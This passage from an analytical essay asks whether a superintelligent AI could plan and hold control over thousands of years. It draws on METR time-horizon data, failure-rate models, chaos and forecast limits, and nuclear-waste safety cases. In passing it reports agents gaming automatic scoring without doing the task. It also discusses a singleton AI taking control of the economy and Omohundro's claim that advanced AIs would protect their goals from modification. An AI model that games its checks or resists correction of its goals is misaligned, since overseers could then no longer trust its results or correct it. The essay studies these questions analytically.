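AI Impacts, a research group, has put part of this argument to AI researchers. Its October 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Some of them considered the following argument. If AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress will speed up, including progress in AI itself, and this feedback loop could make it more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, 299 people answered:

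| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument was likely to be right, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely. Those who thought it unlikely may have had different reasons. One might think that experiments would limit progress to three times its present speed, while another might expect a tenfold speed-up after 15 years instead of five.

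The forecasts in the same survey depended heavily on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), the participants' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation until 2116. A machine that was better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many participants didn't have a settled view. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey, a large change for one year.

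More recent forecasts have the same problem of unclear terms. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that "AGI" has come to mean something weaker as it has become more popular. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute raised its estimates of AI's impact in 2040, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). The panel used a scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. AI could reach a high level on this scale by changing work and politics, without anyone building a molecular machine.

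METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, separated the steps more clearly in a pilot study with experts and superforecasters. It first asked how likely it was that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI could do AI research as well as top human researchers by 2027. It then asked whether such a speed-up would have extreme effects, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving in a year. A forecaster could expect the speed-up and still doubt the physical effects.

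None of these questions is about molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of how many reactions would fail in building a molecular factory. Their answers are better evidence of what they assume about research in general than of whether a particular machine is feasible.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is often slow because organisations have to change how they work, and because regulators and users are cautious where mistakes can kill people. For example, electric motors brought factories limited benefits until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices to suit the motors, which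 took decades.

People already adopt some AI very quickly, but that is weak evidence of how fast they would adopt robot-run mines. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that cheating with AI has become ubiquitous at universities. These uses need no new buildings and hardly anyone's permission.

A better reply is that Cotra's forecast doesn't require the whole economy to adopt anything, because one company could use AI systems to develop a technology in its own laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect institutions to lag behind, and regard this as a danger. They imagine the technology and politics of the last century at ten times the speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Institutions would then have to deal with new weapons before agreeing on any rules.

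Who is right probably depends on the technology. A dangerous molecule might need one laboratory and a few suppliers, but an economy that doubles every year needs land, mines and power lines. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for economic growth, unless an AI system no longer needs anyone's permission.

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes the objection that research itself is getting harder. Computer chips, farming and cancer treatment have all become harder to improve, possibly because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Genewein and colleagues likewise point out that the effort AI adds has to outpace the growing effort each field requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse already account for this rising difficulty in β, so the slowdown alone doesn't refute them unless they are wrong about how difficult the remaining problems are or how much useful work AI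 systems can do.

*Making AI Inevitable* also questions that work, because systems that learn from human data may only imitate people and may get worse if they train mostly on their own output. AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, as Binder mentions, and this is good evidence that they can do more than imitate. But mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, so this success is weaker evidence that AI systems could quickly develop new machines.

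## How long a task current AI agents can finish

No one has tested an AI system on anything like planning over thousands of years, the second ability in the claim. Researchers have measured how long a task an *agent* can finish. An agent is an AI model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. In about four years, the length of these tasks has risen from 30 seconds to roughly a working week. A few more years of the same growth would bring it to a thousand years of work, but that is different from a plan that runs for a thousand years.

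### METR's method

The usual measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR works it out. METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which amounts to this:

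P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes people time t, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P(t) is 80%. If b is 1, for example, it is a quarter of h.

The human time measures how hard a task is. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours, and usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The people METR times have little context for each task, like new employees. Someone who already knew the project could often do the same work much faster.

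*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in May. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest figure second-hand, attributing it to the news site The Information.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
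| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few were left that could show the limit of its ability, and its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks. METR also had few human times for comparison on long tasks. When it revised its collection in January, it had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

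Agents also sometimes cheat by satisfying the automatic scoring without doing the task. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR's staff look for such runs and correct the scores, but they may miss some.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which should make figures above 16 hours more meaningful than they were in May, although the paper's full title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

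### Seventeen doublings

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, largely because their data start later. In January METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Metavert gives 129 days for METR's fit since 2023 (confidence interval 104 to 158). Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. A fit to only two years of models depends heavily on the last few points, which are the noisiest.

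Someone who works 2,000 hours a year does two million hours of work in a thousand years. That is 125,000 times 16 hours, or just under 17 doublings. Starting from a 40-hour week, it takes between 15 and 16 doublings.

| Time for one doubling | Years from 16 hours | Years from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 3.6 months | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| 4 months | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 129 days | 6.0 | 5.5 |
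| 7 months | 9.9 | 9.1 |

So the trend would reach a thousand years of work between about 2030 and 2036, almost regardless of the starting point. But this assumes the trend continues for more doublings than the whole series in the first table, which went from 30 seconds to 40 hours in only about 12 doublings.

The extrapolation also treats every doubling as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1 came from crossing this easier range. Above 30 minutes, Fithian finds that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, which gives the extrapolation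 some support, but nobody has data for tasks that take a year, let alone a thousand years.

### Lower numbers from real work

Agents do worse on the work that AI companies give them than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of real research tasks agents completed without help rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. By October, an agent therefore had an even chance of finishing a task of perhaps two or three hours, while the best model in METR's tests had an even chance at tasks of about 40 hours.

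In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on such work is far shorter still, at 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is counted, since a specialist may do a job up to ten times faster than the people METR times. That would still leave a factor of three or four to explain.

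A fixed gap would delay the thousand-year date by only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings at four months each. But Naam also observes that the gap is growing, which matters more. Between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose much more slowly than the trend in METR's tests predicts. Four months is a short period, but if that continued, the doubling times in the table would be too short for real work.

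The November update found a similar weakness in tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills would matter to someone choosing a plan whose results won't be known for centuries.

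### Labour and calendar time

Even if the trend held for 17 doublings, it would not show that an agent could plan over thousands of years. The time horizon measures how much human labour a task takes, and an agent that worked day and night at ten times human speed would finish two million hours of that labour in about 23 years, without needing to plan any further ahead.

Some jobs instead need only a little labour spread over a very long time. Inspecting a nuclear waste site for one hour a year for a thousand years takes 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. No single inspection is difficult, but it is hard to keep the records readable, replace the inspector many times and persuade each new government to keep paying. Similarly, Cologne Cathedral took 632 years to build, and hardly anyone worked on it for nearly three centuries of that time.

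METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A real two-million-hour task would be more like debugging a huge system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. No individual has ever done a task that long, so METR would have no human completion time to measure.

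The tasks also give the agent quick, clear feedback. A programmer can run a program, read the error message and try again within a minute. METR's original paper noted that agents struggled where such feedback was missing, or where they had to find information that nobody had pointed them to. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: METR's tasks involve no other agents to work with or compete against, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a mistake. An agent trying to keep control of the world for a millennium would face all of these difficulties, and some of its mistakes would become visible only after it was too late to correct them.

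Slow results also make training harder. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a problem and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A computer has to be able to check the answer, preferably soon after the attempt. Developers can't train a model this way on century-long plans, except in a simulation, because they would have to wait a century to see which of its many attempts worked.

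### How failures add up

Long work also has to be reliable. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple model of METR's results. Suppose a task consists of many steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that the risk of failure is the same for every further minute of human work the task contains. The chance of finishing then halves with each additional fixed length of task:

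S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of finishing a task of length t, and the 50% horizon h acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would finish half of its 16-hour tasks, a quarter of its 32-hour tasks and an eighth of its 48-hour tasks. To find the horizon for some other success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and solve for t:

t = h × ln(1/q) / ln 2

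For 80 per cent this gives 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99 per cent it gives 0.0145h, or one sixty-ninth.

METR's original paper measured 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so real agents fell off somewhat faster than Ord's model predicts. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending its fitted curve gives a rough idea. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two approaches compare as follows:

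| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.7 to 4 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2.5 to 10 minutes |

An agent that finishes half of its two-day tasks could therefore be fully trusted only with jobs of a few minutes. On Ord's model, raising the success rate at any given task length from 50 to 99 per cent takes about six more doublings of the length an agent can finish half the time, or two years if each doubling takes four months.

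Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his newer conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Other researchers had fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

The constant s sets the scale, and κ (kappa) determines how the risk changes as the work proceeds. The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton (2026) found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. METR's measured ratios of four to six correspond to values between about 0.63 and 0.82, which are within Hamilton's range for the models.

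The difference is large on long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate has about a 0.1% chance of finishing. With κ at 0.7, the chance is about 3%, and with the human value it is about 20%. The human figure fits the common experience that someone who has got through the first month of a project usually understands it.

But the curve may show only that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half 16 hours, and that the risk of failure within each task stays constant. At the start, the average failure rate is about 37 per cent per hour. After eight hours, nearly all the attempts at hard tasks have failed. Almost all the remaining attempts are at easy tasks, so the average has fallen to about 5 per cent per hour even though the agent hasn't become more reliable at either kind of task.

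*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that time-horizon curves cannot distinguish these two explanations, because they compare different tasks. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same task many times. METR's data suggest that differences between tasks matter a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

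For very long work, whether agents really become steadier as they go matters more than the exact value of κ. An agent that did could be left alone once it had started well. But if agents only seem steadier because the longest runs are on easy tasks, an agent running an industry for centuries would eventually meet a task it fails on every attempt.

### A million steps without a mistake

Checking can also produce a low failure rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) introduced a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99 per cent of the time would have about one chance in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ of finishing without an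 error.

MAKER gives every move to a fresh copy of a small language model, which sees the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and nothing else. The system asks for the same move several times, throws out answers that are too long or badly formatted, and accepts a move once it leads every alternative by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with one another, the chance of accepting the right move is

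1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99 and k at 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, which gives roughly a one in three chance of completing the puzzle without an error. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to about 99 per cent. The extra votes add little computation because most moves are settled after the first few answers. Meyerson and colleagues' system made all of the roughly one million moves correctly.

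The experiment shows that small errors don't always ruin a long sequence. The same arithmetic applies to the carbon transfers in Ottawa, except that a misplaced atom has to be found and removed, while a language model's wrong answer can be thrown away.

Voting works only if each copy is right more often than not and someone has divided the work into steps with a clear right answer. A long plan may not meet these conditions. At p = 0.4 and k = 3, the system would choose the right move only 23 per cent of the time, and more votes would make it worse. Here the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and a few lines of ordinary code could have solved the puzzle. No copy of the model had to choose a goal or keep track of what had happened a thousand moves earlier.

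### Running a business for months

Running a business tests memory and judgement more directly, because the owner has to keep making decisions that affect one another. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the start-up Andon Labs, gave language models $500 to run a simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices.

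Some runs made good money, but every model had runs that collapsed. Typically an agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, then kept acting on the mistake instead of going back to selling drinks. One agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The collapses didn't clearly coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone probably wouldn't have prevented them.

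Newer models do much better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the $500 into about $8,000 on average in a later version that simulates a full year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000.

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had an earlier Claude model run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025, with people to restock the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. By December 2025, newer models with better tools for tracking stock and costs had mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

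These experiments are closer to long-term planning than METR's tasks are, because an early decision can cause trouble weeks later. But a shop gets sales figures every day, so an owner who sets the wrong price on Monday can change it on Tuesday. An agent can therefore do well for a year by correcting its mistakes daily, without planning more than a week ahead.

### What would show long-range planning

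A better test would vary the amount of work and the delay before results separately. Researchers could give agents jobs that each take ten hours of work, but whose results arrive after a simulated month, decade or century, with no useful feedback in between. If agents succeeded as often with long delays as with short ones, that would be evidence of planning ability that the time horizon doesn't capture. If their success rate fell as the delay grew, researchers could measure how fast.

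The agent would also have to beat a competent but short-sighted rival. In a simulated forest, for example, pine might pay off after 30 years and oak after 120, while storms, pests and prices change in ways the agent has to work out from past records. A short-sighted manager would plant whatever raised the value of the land next year. An agent that accepted lower returns for decades and reliably ended up richer would have shown that it can plan for the long term, which no amount of debugging can show. It would have to do so in many forests with different rules, because in a single forest it might succeed just by always favouring oak.

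Even this would test planning only in a world whose rules someone had written down. It would not show how far anyone can foresee the real inventions, wars and rivals that no programmer thought to include, or whether an agent would still have the oak as its goal after 120 years. Asking a model to plan from the year 1500 would be a poor substitute for testing it on the real future, because its training data includes what happened next.

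Researchers could also record an agent's real decisions now and score them in five or ten years. Ten years is only a hundredth of a millennium, but the results would show how quickly the agent's advantage over a short-sighted rival shrinks. If that advantage halved every decade, a plan for the year 3000 would be hardly better than a guess.

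## How far ahead the world can be predicted

How quickly a planner's advantage fades depends on what it has to predict. Astronomers can predict the positions of the planets thousands of years ahead, but nobody can predict whether it will rain in Paris a month from now. Both planets and weather follow known laws of physics, but small errors in the starting measurements grow much faster when predicting the weather.

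### Why better measurements buy so little time

In a *chaotic* system, two almost identical starting states eventually lead to very different results. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this famous with simple computer models of the weather. Lorenz (1975) explained that if forecasters' observations can't show which of several similar states is the true one, they have no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

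Small errors in such a system grow exponentially. The *Lyapunov time*, τ, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the error is δ at the start, and the forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = τ ln(Δ/δ)

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) measured this growth in GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. When two forecasts started from slightly different states, the gap between them doubled about once a day after the first few days, which makes τ about 1.44 days.

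Suppose the starting error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the forecast lasts about ten days. It lasts 20 days if the instruments are 1,000 times better, and 30 days if they are a million times better. Each thousandfold improvement adds another ten days.

Errors would grow the same way in a superintelligence's predictions. If its only error at the start were 10⁻³⁵ metres, and that error doubled every day, it would exceed the diameter of the Earth in about 140 days. That starting error is roughly the Planck length, below which physicists doubt that distance has any ordinary meaning.

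The formula is only a guide, because Lyapunov times strictly describe infinitely small errors. *Localized Lyapunov exponents and the prediction of predictability* points out that errors that small can't limit a forecast, and that the growth of larger ones doesn't follow the formula exactly. The rate at which errors grow also varies from one moment to the next. Smith, Ziehmann and Fraedrich (1999), in *Uncertainty Dynamics and Predictability in Chaotic Systems*, proved that one of Lorenz's models has regions where all tiny errors shrink for a while.

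### The two-week limit on weather

According to the formula, good enough instruments could extend a forecast indefinitely. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere may not allow this, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow faster than errors in large storms and then spread to larger features. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized features to the largest ones and two and a half days to spread from smaller features to medium-sized ones, and that the time keeps halving with each further step down in size. The total never exceeds ten days, however small the feature in which the error starts.

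Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, says this fixed horizon is the true meaning of the butterfly effect. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow have such a horizon, as *The real butterfly effect* (2014) acknowledges. But that paper finds evidence from simulations and weather forecasts that the atmosphere behaves as if it has one, though only some of the time, over the range of sizes that matters to forecasters.

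In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues looked for the limit using two of the most detailed global weather models. They started ten forecasts from states that differed by only a tenth of the uncertainty in real measurements. In one winter case, the forecasts after 15 days differed from one another almost as much as random days from the same time of year. Useful forecasts for the middle latitudes reached about ten days ahead, up from seven 30 years earlier. The researchers estimated that cutting the starting error to a tenth would add up to five more days. The formula gives a fairly close 3.3 days if errors double once a day. Zhang put the final limit at about two weeks on average, according to Penn State.

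Machine-learned models have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather can be predicted. For 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim had a program adjust the starting state of one such model, GraphCast, until its forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the error after ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 cases with a longer period of adjustment, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and still had some detectable skill after 33.

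So there are starting states from which GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about a month, but finding them required data on the later weather. Some of the adjustments also offset faults in GraphCast. The adjusted states cut errors in four-day forecasts by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, a machine-learned model with a different design.

GraphCast also lacks the very fast early growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Vonich and Hakim suggest this may not be a flaw, because small-scale errors might have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, instead attribute it to the training data for such models, which leave out the small, fast events that make errors grow. The models learn how those events affect the weather on average, but not how they spoil a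 forecast.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the steps got shorter, small errors grew faster, and the length of a skilful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. They found the same pattern in a much simpler artificial system, for which they could give the models complete data. Doing so made the models behave more like the system itself but forecast its large-scale changes about seven times worse.

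This is good evidence that errors grow slowly in a machine-learned model because of its training data, so that slow growth can't show that the atmosphere lacks the butterfly effect. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* that four newer models, which produce a range of possible forecasts, also did not reproduce the fast early growth of small errors, though the team tested only one starting date. An AI system may forecast large weather patterns well without following every gust, but none of these teams produced a skilful daily forecast beyond two weeks without hindsight.

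### From months to millions of years

Forecasters can predict further ahead if they predict in less detail or predict something that changes slowly. The European weather centre ECMWF reported that its 2013 system could predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of rain that travels east through the tropics, about 27 days ahead. It could also predict the average monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, several months ahead.

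Astronomers can forecast the positions of the planets much further ahead, although the orbits are chaotic too. The astronomer Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that errors in the orbits of the inner planets grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after ten million years, and to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the position a thousand times more accurately would add 30 million years to the forecast, just as it added ten days to the weather forecast.

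| Subject | Rough forecast horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Daily weather, at present | 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Daily weather, estimated limit | two weeks | Penn State |
| Madden–Julian oscillation | 27 days | ECMWF |
| El Niño sea temperatures | several months | ECMWF |
| Orbits of the inner planets | tens of millions of years | Laskar |

Over a thousand years, chaos multiplies an error in the Earth's orbit by only about 1.0002. A planner could therefore work out much of the route now for a spacecraft travelling between planets in the year 3000. If the launch needed clear skies, the planner could forecast them only a few days ahead.

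Even when exact prediction is impossible, a forecaster can often estimate probabilities. Paris will probably be colder in January 3000 than in the following July. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the solar system's next five billion years 2,501 times, with starting positions for Mercury that differed by less than a metre. In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit stretched far enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun. Nobody can tell which outcome will occur, but a planner could still prepare for the bad ones.

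### Forecasts about people

No one has measured a Lyapunov time for politics, so the evidence comes from asking people for forecasts and waiting to see whether they were right. Philip Tetlock's superforecasters did well on questions about the coming year or so. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for forecasts that looked much further ahead.

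The forecasts date from 1988 and 1997, when specialists and well-informed generalists estimated how likely particular countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or have their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being right.

The specialists were more accurate than the generalists on nuclear weapons, but no more accurate on borders, even over the shorter periods. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. A likely reason is that a nuclear programme needs years of work and large buildings, which experts can watch for, while a state can collapse quickly. Within five years of the 1988 forecasts, the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had all broken up.

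Expert knowledge can help forecast events 25 years ahead, at least on a well-chosen subject. But countries without nuclear weapons usually stay without them for decades, so even a forecaster who always predicts no change will often be right. A thousand years is 40 times as long as 25, and over that time "no change" would be a very poor forecast for almost any border.

AI systems have been catching up with the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, but over periods much shorter than thousands of years. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5,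 scored 0.101. Extrapolating the trend, it expected the models to match superforecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

ForecastBench began in 2024, so even a clear win for AI in 2026 would cover only forecasts of events between a few days and roughly two years ahead. It couldn't show whether an AI system would beat people at forecasting 25 years ahead, let alone whether anyone can forecast politics a thousand years ahead.

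### Ten thousand years underground

People who bury nuclear waste have had to think thousands of years ahead. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico holds waste from the American nuclear weapons programme in a layer of salt about 650 metres down. Federal rules require that, over the first 10,000 years, the chance of more than a set amount of radioactivity escaping is below one in ten, and the chance of more than ten times that amount escaping is below one in 1,000.

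To check this, the Department of Energy simulates thousands of possible futures, each with its own random sequence of accidents. It repeats the simulations with different values for things it can't measure exactly, such as how easily brine moves through the salt. The result is a curve that gives the probability of each size of leak. The department needs to know only that few of these futures are bad, so it doesn't have to predict which one will happen.

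The main danger is that someone drills into the waste while looking for oil or gas. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told the department to assume that people would keep drilling with present methods, at the region's average rate over the past century, and that guards would protect the site for at most 100 years. The department therefore didn't have to predict who would be living in New Mexico in 9,000 years.

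In the department's 1996 application, this gave about 47 deep boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, so drilling would hit waste covering a tenth of a square kilometre about five times. By the 2019 application, only 23 years later and after an oil boom, the rate assumed for the 10,000 years had roughly doubled.

In the early 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories also asked experts, including an anthropologist, a linguist and an astronomer, to imagine future societies and design markers that would warn people away whatever language they spoke. The EPA later refused to let the department assume in its calculations that such markers would reduce the drilling rate.

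Finland's Onkalo repository for spent nuclear fuel lies more than 400 metres down in rock nearly two billion years old. Its owner, Posiva, plans to seal the fuel in copper canisters and pack clay around them. For its safety case, Posiva calculated how groundwater and corrosion would affect the canisters, what would leak if some failed, and how ice sheets might press down on the rock and crack it in future ice ages.

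For the first several thousand years, Finnish regulators limit the yearly radiation dose to the most exposed people to 0.1 millisieverts, a few per cent of what people normally receive from natural sources. To calculate a dose, Posiva has to assume what people will eat and drink, and the rules let it use present habits. For later periods, the regulators limit how much of each radioactive substance may escape, an amount that doesn't depend on how anyone lives. Posiva also has to consider the possibility that someone will drill a well at the site or hit a canister.

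Both projects are decent evidence that institutions can reason usefully about 10,000 years, but they chose places where very little happens and used fixed assumptions instead of forecasting human behaviour. Few ambitious plans could do the same. No one has yet been able to check the results against more than a tiny part of the period. In 2014, 15 years after WIPP opened, a drum burst underground because workers at Los Alamos had packed its waste with the wrong kind of cat litter. The 10,000-year calculations start after the site closes, so they didn't cover this mistake.

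### Steering instead of predicting

A repository has to work without anyone looking after it, but an active planner could keep correcting its course. Such correction is the best reply to the limits on prediction, because a planner doesn't have to predict what it can control. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 °C for decades without a weather forecast, by repeatedly measuring the temperature and turning the heating on if the room is too cold.

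The same formula shows why this works. If a controller checks the system after every interval s, an error of size δ grows only to

δe^(s/τ)

before the next correction. With errors that double every day, a daily check has to deal with only a doubling. The controller could stay on course for a thousand years while never looking more than a day or so ahead, provided it could measure the error, push hard enough to correct it, and do both in time.

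Chaos can help with control, because small causes have large effects. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that tiny, well-timed pushes can keep a chaotic system in a regular pattern. But the pushes have to be accurate, so Genewein and colleagues list finite precision as a limit on control as well as on prediction. A controller that can't detect a disturbance while it is small has to use much more force later.

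A planner could also make its surroundings simpler. A farmer who builds a greenhouse no longer has to worry about frost, and a singleton could simplify much more, for example by replacing thousands of independent companies with machines it had designed. The economy would then be easier to predict, but only because the singleton had already taken control of it.

Rivals make steering much harder because they can counter a system's actions and, unlike the weather, deliberately mislead it. Suppose a housemate wants the room cold and opens a window whenever the heating comes on. The thermostat keeps the heating on, and whether the room warms up depends on how strong the heater is. A cleverer housemate could hold a cup of hot tea next to the sensor. The thermostat would then turn the heating off in a freezing room, because it has no other source of information to correct the sensor's false reading.

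A rival can make itself hard for a superintelligence to predict. In the game of matching pennies, two players secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by tossing a fair coin will win half the rounds on average against any opponent, however intelligent.

Real rivals can't hide so completely. An army needs fuel and roads whatever its general decides, and a better observer could learn a lot from watching both. Greater intelligence should help against rivals, especially over months, but the advantage is hard to maintain over centuries if they survive and learn from each defeat. Rivals can adapt even without intelligence. Penicillin-resistant bacteria spread through hospitals within a few years of the drug's introduction.

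So the reply is strongest for Bostrom's singleton, which could correct its mistakes for as long as it stayed unopposed. It is much weaker for a system that still has to defeat its opponents, though such a system might need to plan only months or years ahead.

Distance would make a long plan hard to control even without rivals. If something goes wrong at a settlement 100 light-years away, the news takes a century to reach Earth and the correction takes another century to get back, so no controller on Earth could fix problems there as they arise. Whatever is in charge of the settlement would have to make its own corrections, which would serve the original plan only if it still had the same aim.

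## Whether one goal could be kept for thousands of years

The main reason to expect a distant settlement to keep its original goal is that an agent that changes its goal usually becomes less likely to achieve the original one. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification.

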